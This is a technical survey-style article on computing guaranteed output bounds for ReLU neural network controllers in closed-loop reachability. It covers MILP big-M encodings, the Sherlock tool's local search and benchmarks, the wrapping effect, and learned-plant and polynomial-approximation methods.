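# Optimization-based output range analysis in closed-loop reachability

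## The closed loop, the range problem and how precision is lost

Output range analysis computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a neural network's outputs over a set of inputs. In closed-loop reachability, the network controls a physical system, such as a vehicle or a robot arm, and engineers use the bounds to work out every state the system could reach. The bounds come from solving optimization problems, mainly linear programs and mixed-integer linear programs.

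Reachability analysis covers a whole region of starting states at once, so it can prove that none of them leads to a failure. Simulation can find failures, but even thousands of runs can miss a rare one because the region contains infinitely many states. Computing exact bounds on a network's output can take a solver a very long time. Quick bounds are loose, and in a closed loop the looseness from one step carries into the input of the next. It therefore matters a good deal which steps are bounded exactly.

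### The loop and the properties to prove

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, use an inverted pendulum as their running example. The pendulum is the plant, the physical system under control. Its state x is a pair of numbers, the angle and the angular velocity. An update rule f gives the state one time step later, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where u_t is the control input, here a torque at the pivot. The controller c picks that torque from the current state, u_t = c(x_t). Plant and controller together form the closed loop:

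x_{t+1} = f(x_t, c(x_t)).

Many plants are described by differential equations instead of step-by-step rules. The controller then usually samples the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant between samples.

The exact starting state is unknown, so the analysis begins from an initial set, such as all angles within a degree of vertical. The reachable set at time t is the set of all states the closed loop can occupy at that time, starting from anywhere in the initial set. The obvious way to compute it is to find all successors of the current set, make the result the new current set, and repeat.

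The two kinds of property to prove are safety, which requires the system to stay out of an unsafe set, and goal-reaching, which requires it to arrive in a goal set within a time limit. In *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) write both as conditions on the reachable set, which must not intersect the unsafe set at any time up to T and must lie inside the goal set at time T. Sidrane and colleagues allow a weaker goal condition, in which each trajectory must enter the goal set at some step, but not necessarily the same step as the others. To prove this, a solver has to consider all the steps jointly and show that no trajectory stays outside the goal set at every step.

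Reachability is undecidable for nonlinear differential equations, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance. It remains undecidable when a neural network is the controller because, as *ReachNN* (2019) notes, such systems are at least as expressive as nonlinear continuous systems. The problem is decidable for a piecewise-linear plant over a fixed number of steps, but solving it still takes a lot of computation. The usual approach is therefore to compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state and possibly some extra ones. If this set avoids the unsafe set or fits inside the goal, so does the true reachable set.

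A method that works like this is sound, meaning that whenever it reports a property as proved, the property holds. It need not be complete. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) calls a solver complete only if it always reaches a verdict and is also right when it reports a violation. An over-approximation may overlap the unsafe set only in its extra states, and the solver can then return a spurious counterexample, a failure that the real system never produces. Soundness alone does not make a method useful, since one that always returned "all of space" as the reachable set would be sound but prove nothing. In practice, methods differ in how many extra states they include and how long they take.

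### The range problem and the solvers behind it

The range problem concerns the controller alone. Given the function F that the network computes and a polyhedron P of inputs (a region described by linear inequalities Ax ≤ b), the problem is to find an interval [l, u] that contains F(x) for every x in P. Dutta, Jha and colleagues, in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, add a tolerance δ > 0, so u may exceed the true maximum of F over P by at most δ, and l may fall below the true minimum by at most δ. Finding u and l requires solving a maximization and a minimization problem, respectively.

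These problems are tractable because the network F is usually piecewise linear. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. Most of this work uses the ReLU, max(z, 0), which outputs 0 when z is negative (the neuron is inactive) and z otherwise (the neuron is active). Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a composition of affine maps (linear maps plus constants), which is itself affine. The input space therefore divides into polyhedral regions with one affine formula on each, and the formulas agree where regions meet.

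On a single region, maximizing F is a linear program (LP), the problem of maximizing a linear function subject to linear constraints. Computers can solve LPs in polynomial time and routinely handle many thousands of variables. For example, let F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.8x on the interval [−1, 1]. If the neuron is active, x lies in [0, 1] and F(x) = 0.2x, with maximum 0.2. If it is inactive, x lies in [−1, 0] and F(x) = −0.8x, with maximum 0.8. The maximum over the whole interval is the larger of the two, 0.8. With k neurons there can be up to 2^k combinations of pieces, which is too many to check one by one for a network of a few hundred neurons.

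A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) covers all the combinations in one problem. It is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here they are 0 or 1, and each indicates which piece one ReLU is on. MILPs are NP-hard in general, and the best known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Solvers use branch and bound, which starts by letting the 0/1 variables take fractional values, so that the MILP becomes an ordinary LP. This LP has fewer restrictions than the MILP, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true one. If these variables are all 0 or 1 in the LP's solution, that solution is also optimal for the MILP. If not, the solver picks a fractional variable, creates one subproblem with it set to 0 and another with it set to 1, and repeats the process on each.

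The solver saves time by discarding subproblems that cannot improve on the best solution found so far. Suppose it already has a genuine solution with value 70, and some subproblem has a relaxed maximum of 65. No solution in that subproblem can exceed 65, so the solver discards it and every combination of pieces below it. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi also add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove fractional solutions while keeping all the integer ones. Dutta and colleagues conclude that speed depends on finding good genuine solutions early, because a higher value lets the solver discard more subproblems.

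Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given region is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in that proof and repaired them. To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it, but they did not show that a suitable input has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the active piece of each neuron and solve the LP that remains. Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from choosing the pieces rather than from the continuum of inputs.

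The hardness half encodes the logic problem 3SAT as a network. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of n true/false variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause has a form such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃". The network has one input xᵢ in [0, 1] per variable. For each input, the output includes the term |xᵢ − ½|, which two ReLUs can compute and which reaches its maximum of ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. Each clause subtracts a ReLU term from the output. For the sample clause, this term is ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), which on 0/1 inputs equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output can therefore reach n/2 if and only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses, so a fast way to compute the exact maximum of a network's output would also solve 3SAT quickly. This network has a single hidden layer and a single output, so the problem is hard even for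 shallow controllers.

A corollary in the same paper is that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of piecewise-linear neurons stays below a fixed bound. In practice, the number that matters is smaller still, because only unstable ReLUs require the solver to consider both linear pieces. These can be identified by quickly calculating pre-activation bounds, which are lower and upper bounds on the value z entering a neuron. If both bounds are positive, the neuron is active on the whole input set, and if both are negative, it is inactive throughout. Either way it is linear there and needs no case split. If the bounds straddle zero, the ReLU is unstable. A large network on a small input set may have few unstable ReLUs, which is why exact analysis succeeds far more often than the worst case suggests.

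### Three sources of lost precision

An exact answer to the range problem is still not an exact reachable set. Between the two, precision can leak out in three places.

Relaxing the controller is one way precision is lost. To avoid case splits on unstable ReLUs, a method can replace each one with linear upper and lower bounds. For example, when z is in [−1, 1], ReLU(z) lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the bounds allow any value from 0 to 0.5. This slack builds up from layer to layer.

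Approximating the plant also loses precision. LP and MILP solvers accept only linear constraints, but a pendulum's equations contain a sine. On the interval [0, 1], the sine lies between 0.84x and 0.84x + 0.061, so a solver can use that band in place of the curve. The band must contain the curve over the whole interval. Sidrane and colleagues point out that some earlier work instead fits a model to data from the plant and verifies the model. Finding no counterexamples for the model then does not justify any claim about the original system.

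The last is discarding the dependence between state and control, and it is the easiest to overlook because it can ruin an analysis in which every separate calculation is exact. A one-dimensional loop is enough to see it. Let the plant be x′ = x + u, where x′ is the next state, and let the controller be a network with two ReLUs:

u = −0.5(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the controller computes u = −0.5x and the closed loop is x′ = 0.5x. Starting from [−1, 1], the reachable set halves at every step and shrinks toward zero.

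A two-stage analysis first solves the range problem for the controller on [−1, 1], which gives the exact range [−0.5, 0.5]. It then passes that interval to the plant, where adding it to the state interval [−1, 1] gives [−1.5, 1.5]. Repeating both stages on [−1.5, 1.5] gives a control range of [−0.75, 0.75] and a next set of [−2.25, 2.25]. The computed set grows by 50% at each step, while the true set halves.

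The system could reach 1.5 only if x = 1 and u = 0.5 occurred together, but the controller outputs −0.5 at x = 1 and 0.5 only at x = −1. The interval [−0.5, 0.5] contains the possible control values but doesn't track which state produces each one, so adding it to the state interval includes combinations that never occur.

Another analysis might be less precise about the controller but keep the state in the formula. If its only bound on u is that u lies within 0.1 of −0.5x, the next state lies within 0.1 of 0.5x, so a set [−w, w] becomes [−(0.5w + 0.1), 0.5w + 0.1].

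| Step | True reachable set | Exact control range, added to the state | Control within 0.1 of −0.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.6 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | ±0.4 |
| 4 | ±0.063 | ±5.06 | ±0.25 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 | ±0.201 |

If the unsafe set is x ≥ 2, the exact range fails to prove safety at step 2, while the inexact formula proves it for all time. However, the set computed with the inexact formula levels off at ±0.2, so it can never show that the system gets within 0.1 of zero, which the real loop does at step 4. In this example, the error in the controller stops the computed set from shrinking below a certain size, while the missing dependence makes the set keep growing.

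Cutting the initial set into smaller pieces delays the blow-up but does not prevent it. A piece of width 0.2 still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so after ten steps it is more than 11 wide. Using more pieces delays the blow-up for more steps, but the number of pieces multiplies with every additional state variable.

Jafarpour and colleagues give a similar example in two dimensions and continuous time. It is more striking in one way, because the plant is stable even without control. The plant obeys ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, and the controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂ only speeds up the return to the origin. They look for a box around the origin, with half-widths ξ₁ and ξ₂, that no trajectory leaves. They show that the controller's output range alone cannot verify any such box. At the point (0, ξ₂) on the top edge, the range permits u = 3ξ₂, which is the controller's output at the opposite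 point (0, −ξ₂). This gives ẋ₂ = ξ₂ > 0, which points out of the box. Substituting the controller's formula into the plant shows that no trajectory leaves a box with ½ ≤ ξ₁/ξ₂ ≤ 5/2. They call the range-only approach "input-output" and the alternative "functional", and remark that the input-output approach in effect treats the controller as an adversary. They also say that functional methods tend to be computationally heavy and scale poorly, which is why people still use ranges.

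The effect is just as clear on realistic controllers. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, tested a benchmark called Tora, a mechanical system with four state variables and a rotating mass, under a controller with 300 neurons. The initial set was only 0.01 wide in each variable. They combined tight output ranges for the network with Flow*, a tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations, and the error grew beyond tolerance after two control steps. When they replaced the range with a polynomial in the state plus an error interval, the analysis ran past 20 steps. This is one benchmark, chosen as a motivating case, but they report that the range-based combination was highly inaccurate on all the benchmarks in their evaluation.

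### The wrapping effect

Any of these errors would be tolerable if it happened once, but in a loop they compound. Each step's computed set is the next step's input, so the successors of any extra states are carried forward too. This compounding is called the wrapping effect. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, describes it as the overestimation that comes from enclosing a set in another set of simple structure, such as a box. Revol also notes that when each enclosure becomes the next starting point, the computed size may grow exponentially even though the exact set stays small.

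*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) works through the classic example of a rotating square, using one of width 0.1 that turns by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is wider by a factor of √2. If each later step turns the previous box and encloses it in a new upright one, the width grows to 0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6 after eight steps, or one full revolution, even though the real square is back where it started and still has width 0.1.

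Revol's own example is a digital filter in which each value depends on the two before it, xₙ = 1.8xₙ₋₁ − 0.9xₙ₋₂ plus a small input term. With ordinary numbers it settles near 14, but with intervals and an initial uncertainty of 0.1, its width is 117 after ten steps and about 10⁶⁷ after two hundred. This growth occurs because widths add whether intervals are added or subtracted, so they follow the recurrence with every coefficient replaced by its absolute value. This turns the filter's contraction by a factor of about 0.95 per step into growth by a factor of about 2.2. In the halving loop, it likewise turns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 into 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

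*Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) distinguishes the "dependency problem", which comes from combining related quantities as though they were unrelated, from the "wrapping effect", which comes from forcing a result into a simple interval shape. By these definitions, the halving loop has only the dependency problem, because an interval describes its one-dimensional reachable set exactly. People who verify neural controllers mostly use "wrapping effect" for the compounding error, whatever its source. This looser usage does little harm as long as one remembers that a better set shape does not restore a lost dependence.

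Compounding error also increases the solver's work. If the halving loop starts from [0.2, 1], both ReLUs are stable and the controller is a single linear function. The true next set is [0.1, 0.5], where both ReLUs are still stable. The range-based calculation instead adds [0.2, 1] and [−0.5, −0.1] to get [−0.3, 0.9]. This interval straddles zero, so both ReLUs become unstable and an exact solver has to split cases over states that the system never visits. A loose step that is fast to compute can therefore slow down later steps, so it does not always save time overall.

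Revol lists several remedies for the linear case. One is to change coordinates at each step so that the box turns with the set. Another is to work out the combined effect of k steps exactly and compute an interval only at every k-th step. If k is large enough, the interval iteration then converges as the true one does. Neural loops involve the same choice of how often to compute a set. Concrete reachability computes an explicit set at every step and restarts from it, and Sidrane and colleagues attribute the compounding looseness of earlier methods to this restarting. Symbolic reachability keeps several steps as constraints in one problem and computes an explicit set only at the end. This preserves the link between a state and the control it triggers from one step to the next, but the problem grows because every step kept this way adds a copy of the network. Twenty steps of a controller with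 300 neurons, such as the one in the Tora test, would give the solver 6,000 ReLUs at once.

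## Sherlock 2018: exact controller ranges by mixed-integer search

Sherlock computes a neural network's output range to within a user-chosen tolerance. Dutta and colleagues presented the tool in 2018 together with their formulation of the range problem. Sherlock encodes the whole ReLU network as a MILP, so the final answer contains no relaxation error, and it reduces the solver's work with a fast local search. It can also bound a closed loop over several steps, but only if a second neural network replaces the plant.

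### Encoding a ReLU with four constraints

Take a neuron with pre-activation value z and output y = max(z, 0). Sherlock gives it a 0/1 variable t and four linear constraints:

- y ≥ z
- y ≤ z + Mt
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ M(1 − t)

This is called a "big-M" encoding, where M is a large constant. If t = 0, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ z + Mt force y = z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. If t = 1, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ M(1 − t) force y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive.

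M must be large enough that each constraint containing it has no effect when that constraint isn't needed. With t = 0, the constraint y ≤ M must not cut off any real output. Dutta and colleagues therefore require M to exceed the largest output of any neuron, but that is not quite enough. With t = 1, y is 0 and the constraint y ≤ z + Mt becomes 0 ≤ z + M, so M must also be at least the magnitude of the most negative pre-activation. Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1] and one neuron computes ReLU(x − 0.5), whose pre-activation ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. Setting M = 1.1 would silently exclude every input below −0.6, and the solver would miss a maximum located there.

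Sherlock avoids this problem by setting M with interval analysis. If every input to a layer has absolute value at most r, then no pre-activation in the layer can exceed ‖W‖∞ · r + max|b| in absolute value, where ‖W‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the weight matrix W, and b is the vector of added constants. Starting from a box around the input polyhedron and applying this bound layer by layer gives a valid M with very little computation. However, the estimate quickly becomes loose. If ‖W‖∞ is 3 in each of five layers, the bound grows by a factor of 243.

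A loose M doesn't change the MILP's answer but makes it harder to find. When branch and bound relaxes t to a fraction, y can be as large as (z + M)/2. At z = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows 0.75 with M = 1.5 and 50 with M = 100. With the looser bound, the solver can discard fewer subproblems.

The encoding is standard in optimization, and others were applying it to networks at about the same time. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used the same four constraints with a "sufficiently large" M. They checked a controller that balances a pole on a cart and proved, for instance, that its output strongly favors pushing right throughout a region of states where the pole leans right. They also pointed out that solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could make an unsafe output look unreachable,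 a problem that affects any method of this kind. To address this, they allow a small slack between layers, minimize the total slack, and accept solutions where it stays below a tolerance such as 10⁻⁶.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) replaced the single M with each neuron's own pre-activation bounds l and u. The two constraints containing M become y ≤ z − lt and y ≤ u(1 − t). For ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1], the bounds are −1.5 and 0.5, and the largest output the relaxation allows at z = 0 falls from 0.75 to 0.375.

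They measured the benefit on a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. Reverting to symmetric bounds, which they attribute to Dutta and colleagues among others, raised the mean time per image from 3.52 to 4,598 seconds. Most of the increase came from solving LPs for pre-activation bounds, which Sherlock does not do, so the time for the main MILP is a fairer comparison. That time still rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds. OvertPoly, a later method, shrinks the integer programs further but loses some precision.

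For smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, Dutta and colleagues divide the neuron's input range into intervals. On interval i, the output y lies within εᵢ of the line aᵢz + bᵢ. Each interval has its own 0/1 variable tᵢ, and these variables must sum to 1. A large multiple of (1 − tᵢ) in each interval's constraints disables them when tᵢ = 0. With a single line over [0, 1], the band containing tanh must be about 0.08 wide. Splitting the interval at 0.5 reduces the width to about 0.014 below the split and 0.023 above it, but adds one more 0/1 variable.

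The switching constant, like M, has to be chosen with care, because it must cover the line's values over the neuron's entire input range. Dutta and colleagues use twice the largest output, which is 2 for tanh. A line of slope 0.92 through the origin reaches 9.2 at z = 10, so subtracting 2 still requires y to be at least about 7, but tanh never exceeds 1. This doesn't affect their results, because the 2018 tool supported only ReLUs. Even with a correct constant, the range would be tight only for the banded network, and the errors εᵢ would pass through all the later layers.

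### Climbing locally, checking globally

A solver could maximize the network's output F over the input polyhedron P in one run, which Dutta and colleagues call the monolithic approach. But a generic MILP solver doesn't use the continuity of F or its gradient, which exists almost everywhere. Sherlock uses both in a local search.

The tool calculates the gradient p of F at a point x, which takes little more computation than evaluating the network. It then solves an LP that maximizes p · x′ over all x′ in P that activate exactly the same neurons as x, which gives the best input in that linear region. One LP can replace many small gradient steps. The solution usually lies on the edge of the region, so a small random perturbation moves it into a neighbouring region with a different gradient, and the search continues from there. The search ends when the improvement or the step becomes too small,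 or after a preset number of iterations.

Local search alone can stop at a local maximum and has no way to recognize one. The complete algorithm for the upper bound alternates it with the MILP solver:

1. Pick a random point in P.
2. Run the local search from that point to reach x̂, and set the target u = F(x̂) + δ.
3. Run the MILP solver until it finds any point in P with F(x) ≥ u, or proves that none exists.
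4. If it finds one, go back to step 2 from there. Otherwise return u.

The proof that this works is short. P is closed and bounded and F is continuous, so F attains a maximum u* somewhere in P. The local search never returns a lower value than it started with, and each successful MILP search raises the value by at least δ. If the first point has value u₀, there can be at most (u* − u₀)/δ successful searches before the value would have to exceed u*, so the algorithm terminates. It stops only when no point in P satisfies F(x) ≥ u, which means that u* < u. At that moment u = F(x̂) + δ, and F(x̂) cannot exceed u*, so u ≤ u* + δ. Together these give

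u* ≤ u ≤ u* + δ.

The guarantee would be the same even if the local search returned its starting point every time; only the number of MILP searches would grow. Soundness depends entirely on the last MILP search, in which the solver has to rule out every combination of active and inactive neurons. This step is NP-hard, and local search does not remove that difficulty, though a high target helps the solver discard subproblems. According to Dutta and colleagues, the local search is worthwhile if it takes less time than the LP relaxations it saves.

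### A two-neuron example

An example is the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1], with δ = 0.05. It equals 0 for negative x, x between 0 and 0.5, and 1 − x between 0.5 and 1, so its exact range is [0, 0.5].

Suppose the random starting point is x = −0.5. Both neurons are inactive throughout [−1, 0], so f and its gradient are zero there and the local search stops without improvement. The target becomes 0.05. The MILP solver can return any x between 0.05 and 0.95, say x = 0.8, where f = 0.2. Both neurons are active there and the gradient is −1, so the LP over [0.5, 1] returns x = 0.5, where f = 0.5. A perturbation to the left changes the gradient to +1, but the next LP returns x = 0.5 again. The new target is 0.55.

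To show that no input reaches 0.55, the solver first relaxes both 0/1 variables. The interval estimate for this layer gives M = 1 · 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the relaxed maximum is (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, at x = 0.5. Since this exceeds 0.55, the solver splits on ReLU(x). The relaxed maximum is 0.5 if that neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Both are below 0.55, so the search ends after three LPs. The solver doesn't need to split on ReLU(x − 0.5) because that neuron enters f with a minus sign. Maximizing f pushes the neuron's output down, and the constraints y ≥ z and y ≥ 0 stop it at the correct value. With M = 100, the first relaxed maximum would have been 50.25. In a network this small, the split removes the excess, but in a deep one the excess spreads through later layers and the solver may need many more splits.

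Sherlock returns 0.55, which exceeds the true maximum by δ. The same procedure for the minimum starts at 0, finds no output at or below −0.05, and returns −0.05. The computed range is [−0.05, 0.55].

An earlier preprint, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017), applied the method to a controller with 500 neurons and three state variables, each between −0.5 and 0.5. It bounded the control input between −2.69 and 3.00. An engineer could compare such a range with the limits of a motor or throttle.

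### The 2018 benchmarks

Dutta and colleagues tested 16 networks, N0 to N15, with δ = 0.05. N0 to N4 imitate known functions of two variables, and most of the others are closed loops unrolled over several steps. They compared Sherlock with a monolithic MILP solved in Gurobi and with Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues that extends the simplex method for LPs with special rules for ReLUs. *Sherlock*, a survey of the tool by Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, reprints the timings. The table lists ten of the networks, with CPU time summed over all cores.

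| Network | Layers | Neurons | Sherlock, 23 cores | One MILP, 23 cores | Sherlock, one core | One MILP, one core | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N0 | 1 | 100 | 1 s | 2.3 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 9 s |
| N3 | 1 | 500 | 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.2 s | 12 min |
| N4 | 1 | 1,000 | 3 min 52 s | 3 min 52 s | 80 s | 36 s | 66 min |
| N9 | 8 | 778 | 18 s | 71 s | 12.5 s | 4.3 s | error |
| N10 | 26 | 2,340 | 50 min | 86 min | 17 min | 19 min | error |
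| N11 | 9 | 1,527 | 5 min 44 s | 55 min | 56 s | 131 s | error |
| N12 | 14 | 2,292 | 24 min | 3 h 46 min | 8 min | 61 min | error |
| N13 | 19 | 3,057 | 4 h 10 min | 61 h | 67 min | 15 h | error |
| N14 | 24 | 3,822 | 73 h | 112 h | 6 h | timeout | error |
| N15 | 127 | 6,845 | 2 min 51 s | timeout | 3 min 27 s | timeout | error |

On one core, Sherlock was faster than the monolithic MILP on all six networks with more than 1,000 neurons. The difference ranged from about 10% on N10 to a factor of 13 on N13, and the MILP did not finish on N14 or N15. The MILP was faster on eight of the ten smaller networks, but this hardly matters in practice because neither method needed more than 80 seconds on any of them.

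With 23 cores, Sherlock used less CPU time than the monolithic MILP on 14 networks, the same on N4 and more on N3. It explored fewer branch-and-bound nodes in only seven of the 15 cases where both methods finished, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to parallel threads exploring more nodes than necessary. On one core, time and node count correspond more closely, but Sherlock still explored about 24,000 nodes on N10 against 19,000 for the monolithic MILP, although the 2018 paper reports that Sherlock explored fewer nodes on all six large networks.

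Using 23 cores instead of one also cut the waiting time for N14 by only about half at best. The 23-core run took 73 hours of CPU time, which is a little over three hours of waiting if every core was busy throughout, while the single-core run took six hours.

Neuron count alone is a poor guide to whether an exact range can be computed in a reasonable time. N15 has the most neurons by far but took only a few minutes, because the random starting point and one local search happened to reach the global maximum and the first LP relaxation was tight enough to certify it without splitting. N14 has about half as many neurons and took hours. The 2017 preprint shows that even small networks can be hard to solve, though it used random networks, a 20-minute limit and a tighter δ of 0.001. With five layers of 50 neurons, Sherlock solved 99 of 100 networks when 5% of the weights were nonzero, 8 when 20%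 were, and none when half were.

The comparison with Reluplex is weaker evidence. Reluplex decides whether an output can fall in a given region but does not compute a range, so Dutta and colleagues used it only to check the bounds that Sherlock had found. It confirmed six, taking between 9 seconds and 95 minutes, and stopped with an internal error on the other ten. Those errors are faults in a research prototype, and we can't infer from them how long the method would have taken.

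These results are from 2018, and faster solvers have since replaced both tools. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex on image classifiers, and it handled a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Much of the speedup came from proving neurons stable before the search. The classifier with 4,804 ReLUs had only about 121 unstable ones for a typical image, and its mean time was 3.5 seconds. A network with the same architecture but different training had about 546, and its mean time was 136 seconds.

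Marabou has succeeded Reluplex, and verifiers such as α,β-CROWN run branch and bound with specialized bounds instead of a general MILP solver. They compute these bounds by passing linear inequalities through the layers, which graphics processors can do for many subproblems at once. This approach still fails on some problems. *Solution aware vs global ReLU selection* points out that the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of important neurons, while the number a verifier can explore grows only linearly with running time. It therefore returns to MILPs, solving many partial ones in which only a few carefully chosen ReLUs keep their 0/1 variables.

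### Unrolling the loop with a learned plant

Sherlock's closed-loop method places the plant in the same MILP as the controller to keep the dependence between state and control. The example plant of Dutta and colleagues obeys the nonlinear equations ẋ = −x³ + y, ẏ = y³ + z, ż = u, which cannot be encoded directly in a MILP. They therefore trained a ReLU network with 300 hidden neurons to predict the next state from the current state and control input. They trained the controller, a network with five hidden layers, to imitate model predictive control, which plans several control inputs ahead by optimization and applies only the first.

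If N_f is the plant network and N_h is the controller, one step of the loop is x₁ = N_f(x₀, N_h(x₀)), which is also a ReLU network. Connecting k copies gives a network that maps x₀ to x_k, so bounding a coordinate of x_k is an ordinary range problem. The same x₀ feeds both the plant and the controller, so the solver can't pair a state with a control input that belongs to a different state. Dutta and colleagues started from a box 0.05 wide in each variable and computed reachable sets until the whole set was within 0.05 of the origin in every coordinate.

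The companion paper *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues) describes the sets in more detail. The method fixes a list of linear expressions in the state variables, called a template, and finds the minimum and maximum of each one. These bounds define a polyhedron with known face directions. The analysis can compute a polyhedron after every step and restart from it, or unroll several steps before computing one.

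The paper states that when the analysis restarts at every step, its bounds at step i lie within iε of the best possible, where ε is Sherlock's tolerance. This cannot be true in general. Under the rule x′ = 2x, an excess of ε after the first step doubles to 2ε at the second, which adds another ε, giving 3ε instead of the claimed 2ε. If a square set of states rotates and is enclosed in an axis-aligned box at each step, the boxes grow even when ε is zero. Unrolling avoids both kinds of growth because it computes the bound on x_k in a single optimization problem, so the bound is within ε of the best possible for any k.

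Unrolling more steps into each problem makes the search much larger. On seven benchmarks with two to four state variables, the time to compute the reachable sets ranged from 7.5 seconds with one step per problem to 63 minutes with five. Proving that the 63-minute system stays in the target region required 16-step problems and took another 112 minutes. These are different systems, so the times do not isolate the effect of unrolling.

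A more serious objection is that the proof holds for two connected neural networks and establishes nothing about the real plant. Dutta and colleagues trained the plant network on simulated data and gave no bound on its error. Even a small error can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the real closed loop is x′ = 1.01x and the learned one is x′ = 0.99x. On [−1, 1] their one-step predictions differ by at most 0.02, but after 100 steps from x = 1 the learned state has shrunk to 0.37 and the real one has grown to 2.7. An exact analysis would correctly prove that the learned loop converges to zero, while the real one diverges. The plant network also models the state only at the sampling instants, so even a perfect fit would leave out what happens between them.

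*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) defines the system to be verified as the learned one. It concedes a "model mismatch" with real robots but argues that its benchmark remains valid. That is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but it doesn't help anyone who has to run the actual machine. Dutta and colleagues have a somewhat better excuse, because their companion paper is meant for plants known only through measurements, with no equation to compare the network with. In their experiments, however, the equations were known, so an error bound was possible in principle.

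Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, show how to prove that a network N stays within ε of the true dynamics f. They divide the state space into boxes and bound f in each box between two parallel linear functions, using a first-order Taylor expansion with a bound on the remainder. Marabou then searches each box for a state where N could be more than ε away from f. If it finds one, they check it against f and split the box if the error there is actually within ε. Once every box passes, each real trajectory that stays in the covered region is also a trajectory of x′ = N(x) + d, for some disturbance d no larger than ε in any coordinate. A safety proof for the disturbed network therefore also applies to the plant within that region.

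In Sherlock's encoding, d would add one bounded continuous variable per state coordinate and step, but no 0/1 variables. In the example above, a disturbance of up to 0.02 lets the learned loop grow from 1 to 1.01 in one step, as the real loop does, which removes the false proof of convergence. Mathiesen and colleagues certified networks for systems with up to seven dimensions.

A verifier can also work without a learned model of the plant. Sidrane and colleagues enclose the plant's known equations in piecewise-linear bounds, while Dutta and colleagues (2019) use the differential equations directly and approximate the controller with a polynomial.

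## Sherlock 2019: a polynomial stand-in for the controller with a certified error

Dutta and colleagues' 2019 method fits a new polynomial to the controller at every control step. No polynomial matches a ReLU network exactly, so a MILP bounds the difference, and the analysis treats that bound as uncertainty in the control input. Flow* then encloses the solutions of the plant's differential equation.

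### A continuous plant under a sampled controller

The plant obeys ẋ = f(x, u, w), where w is a disturbance that can vary over time within fixed limits. The controller reads the state once per control period. In the model, the network computes its output instantly, so a proof does not cover a controller with a noticeable delay.

Tora, the benchmark on which range analysis broke down after two control steps, is a cart on a spring with a weight on a rotating arm inside it. Its equations are

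ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, ẋ₃ = x₄, ẋ₄ = u,

and its control period is 1. Because u is constant during a period, x₄ changes by exactly u in that time, so a tight bound on x₄ depends on preserving the relation between u and the state.

Flow* can track such relations if it receives them as Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial p plus an interval I, and it encloses a function g on a box D if g(z) lies in p(z) + I for every z in D. Here z is the initial state and g(z) is the state the system reaches from it. Two coordinates that both depend on z₁ stay linked because z₁ appears in both polynomials. Flow* can add, multiply and integrate Taylor models. It moves terms above a chosen degree into the interval, which discards their dependence on z.

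Each control period takes four steps:

1. Flow* supplies a Taylor model of the states at the start of the period.
2. Sherlock finds a polynomial q and an error interval J such that the network's output lies in q(x) + J for every state x in that set.
3. Flow* substitutes the Taylor model of x into q and adds J, which gives a Taylor model of the control input.
4. Flow* integrates the differential equation with this input, in short time steps, until the next reading.

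For each short time step, Flow* returns a set that contains every state the system can reach during that step. A safety proof therefore also covers the time between readings, which the learned-plant method left out.

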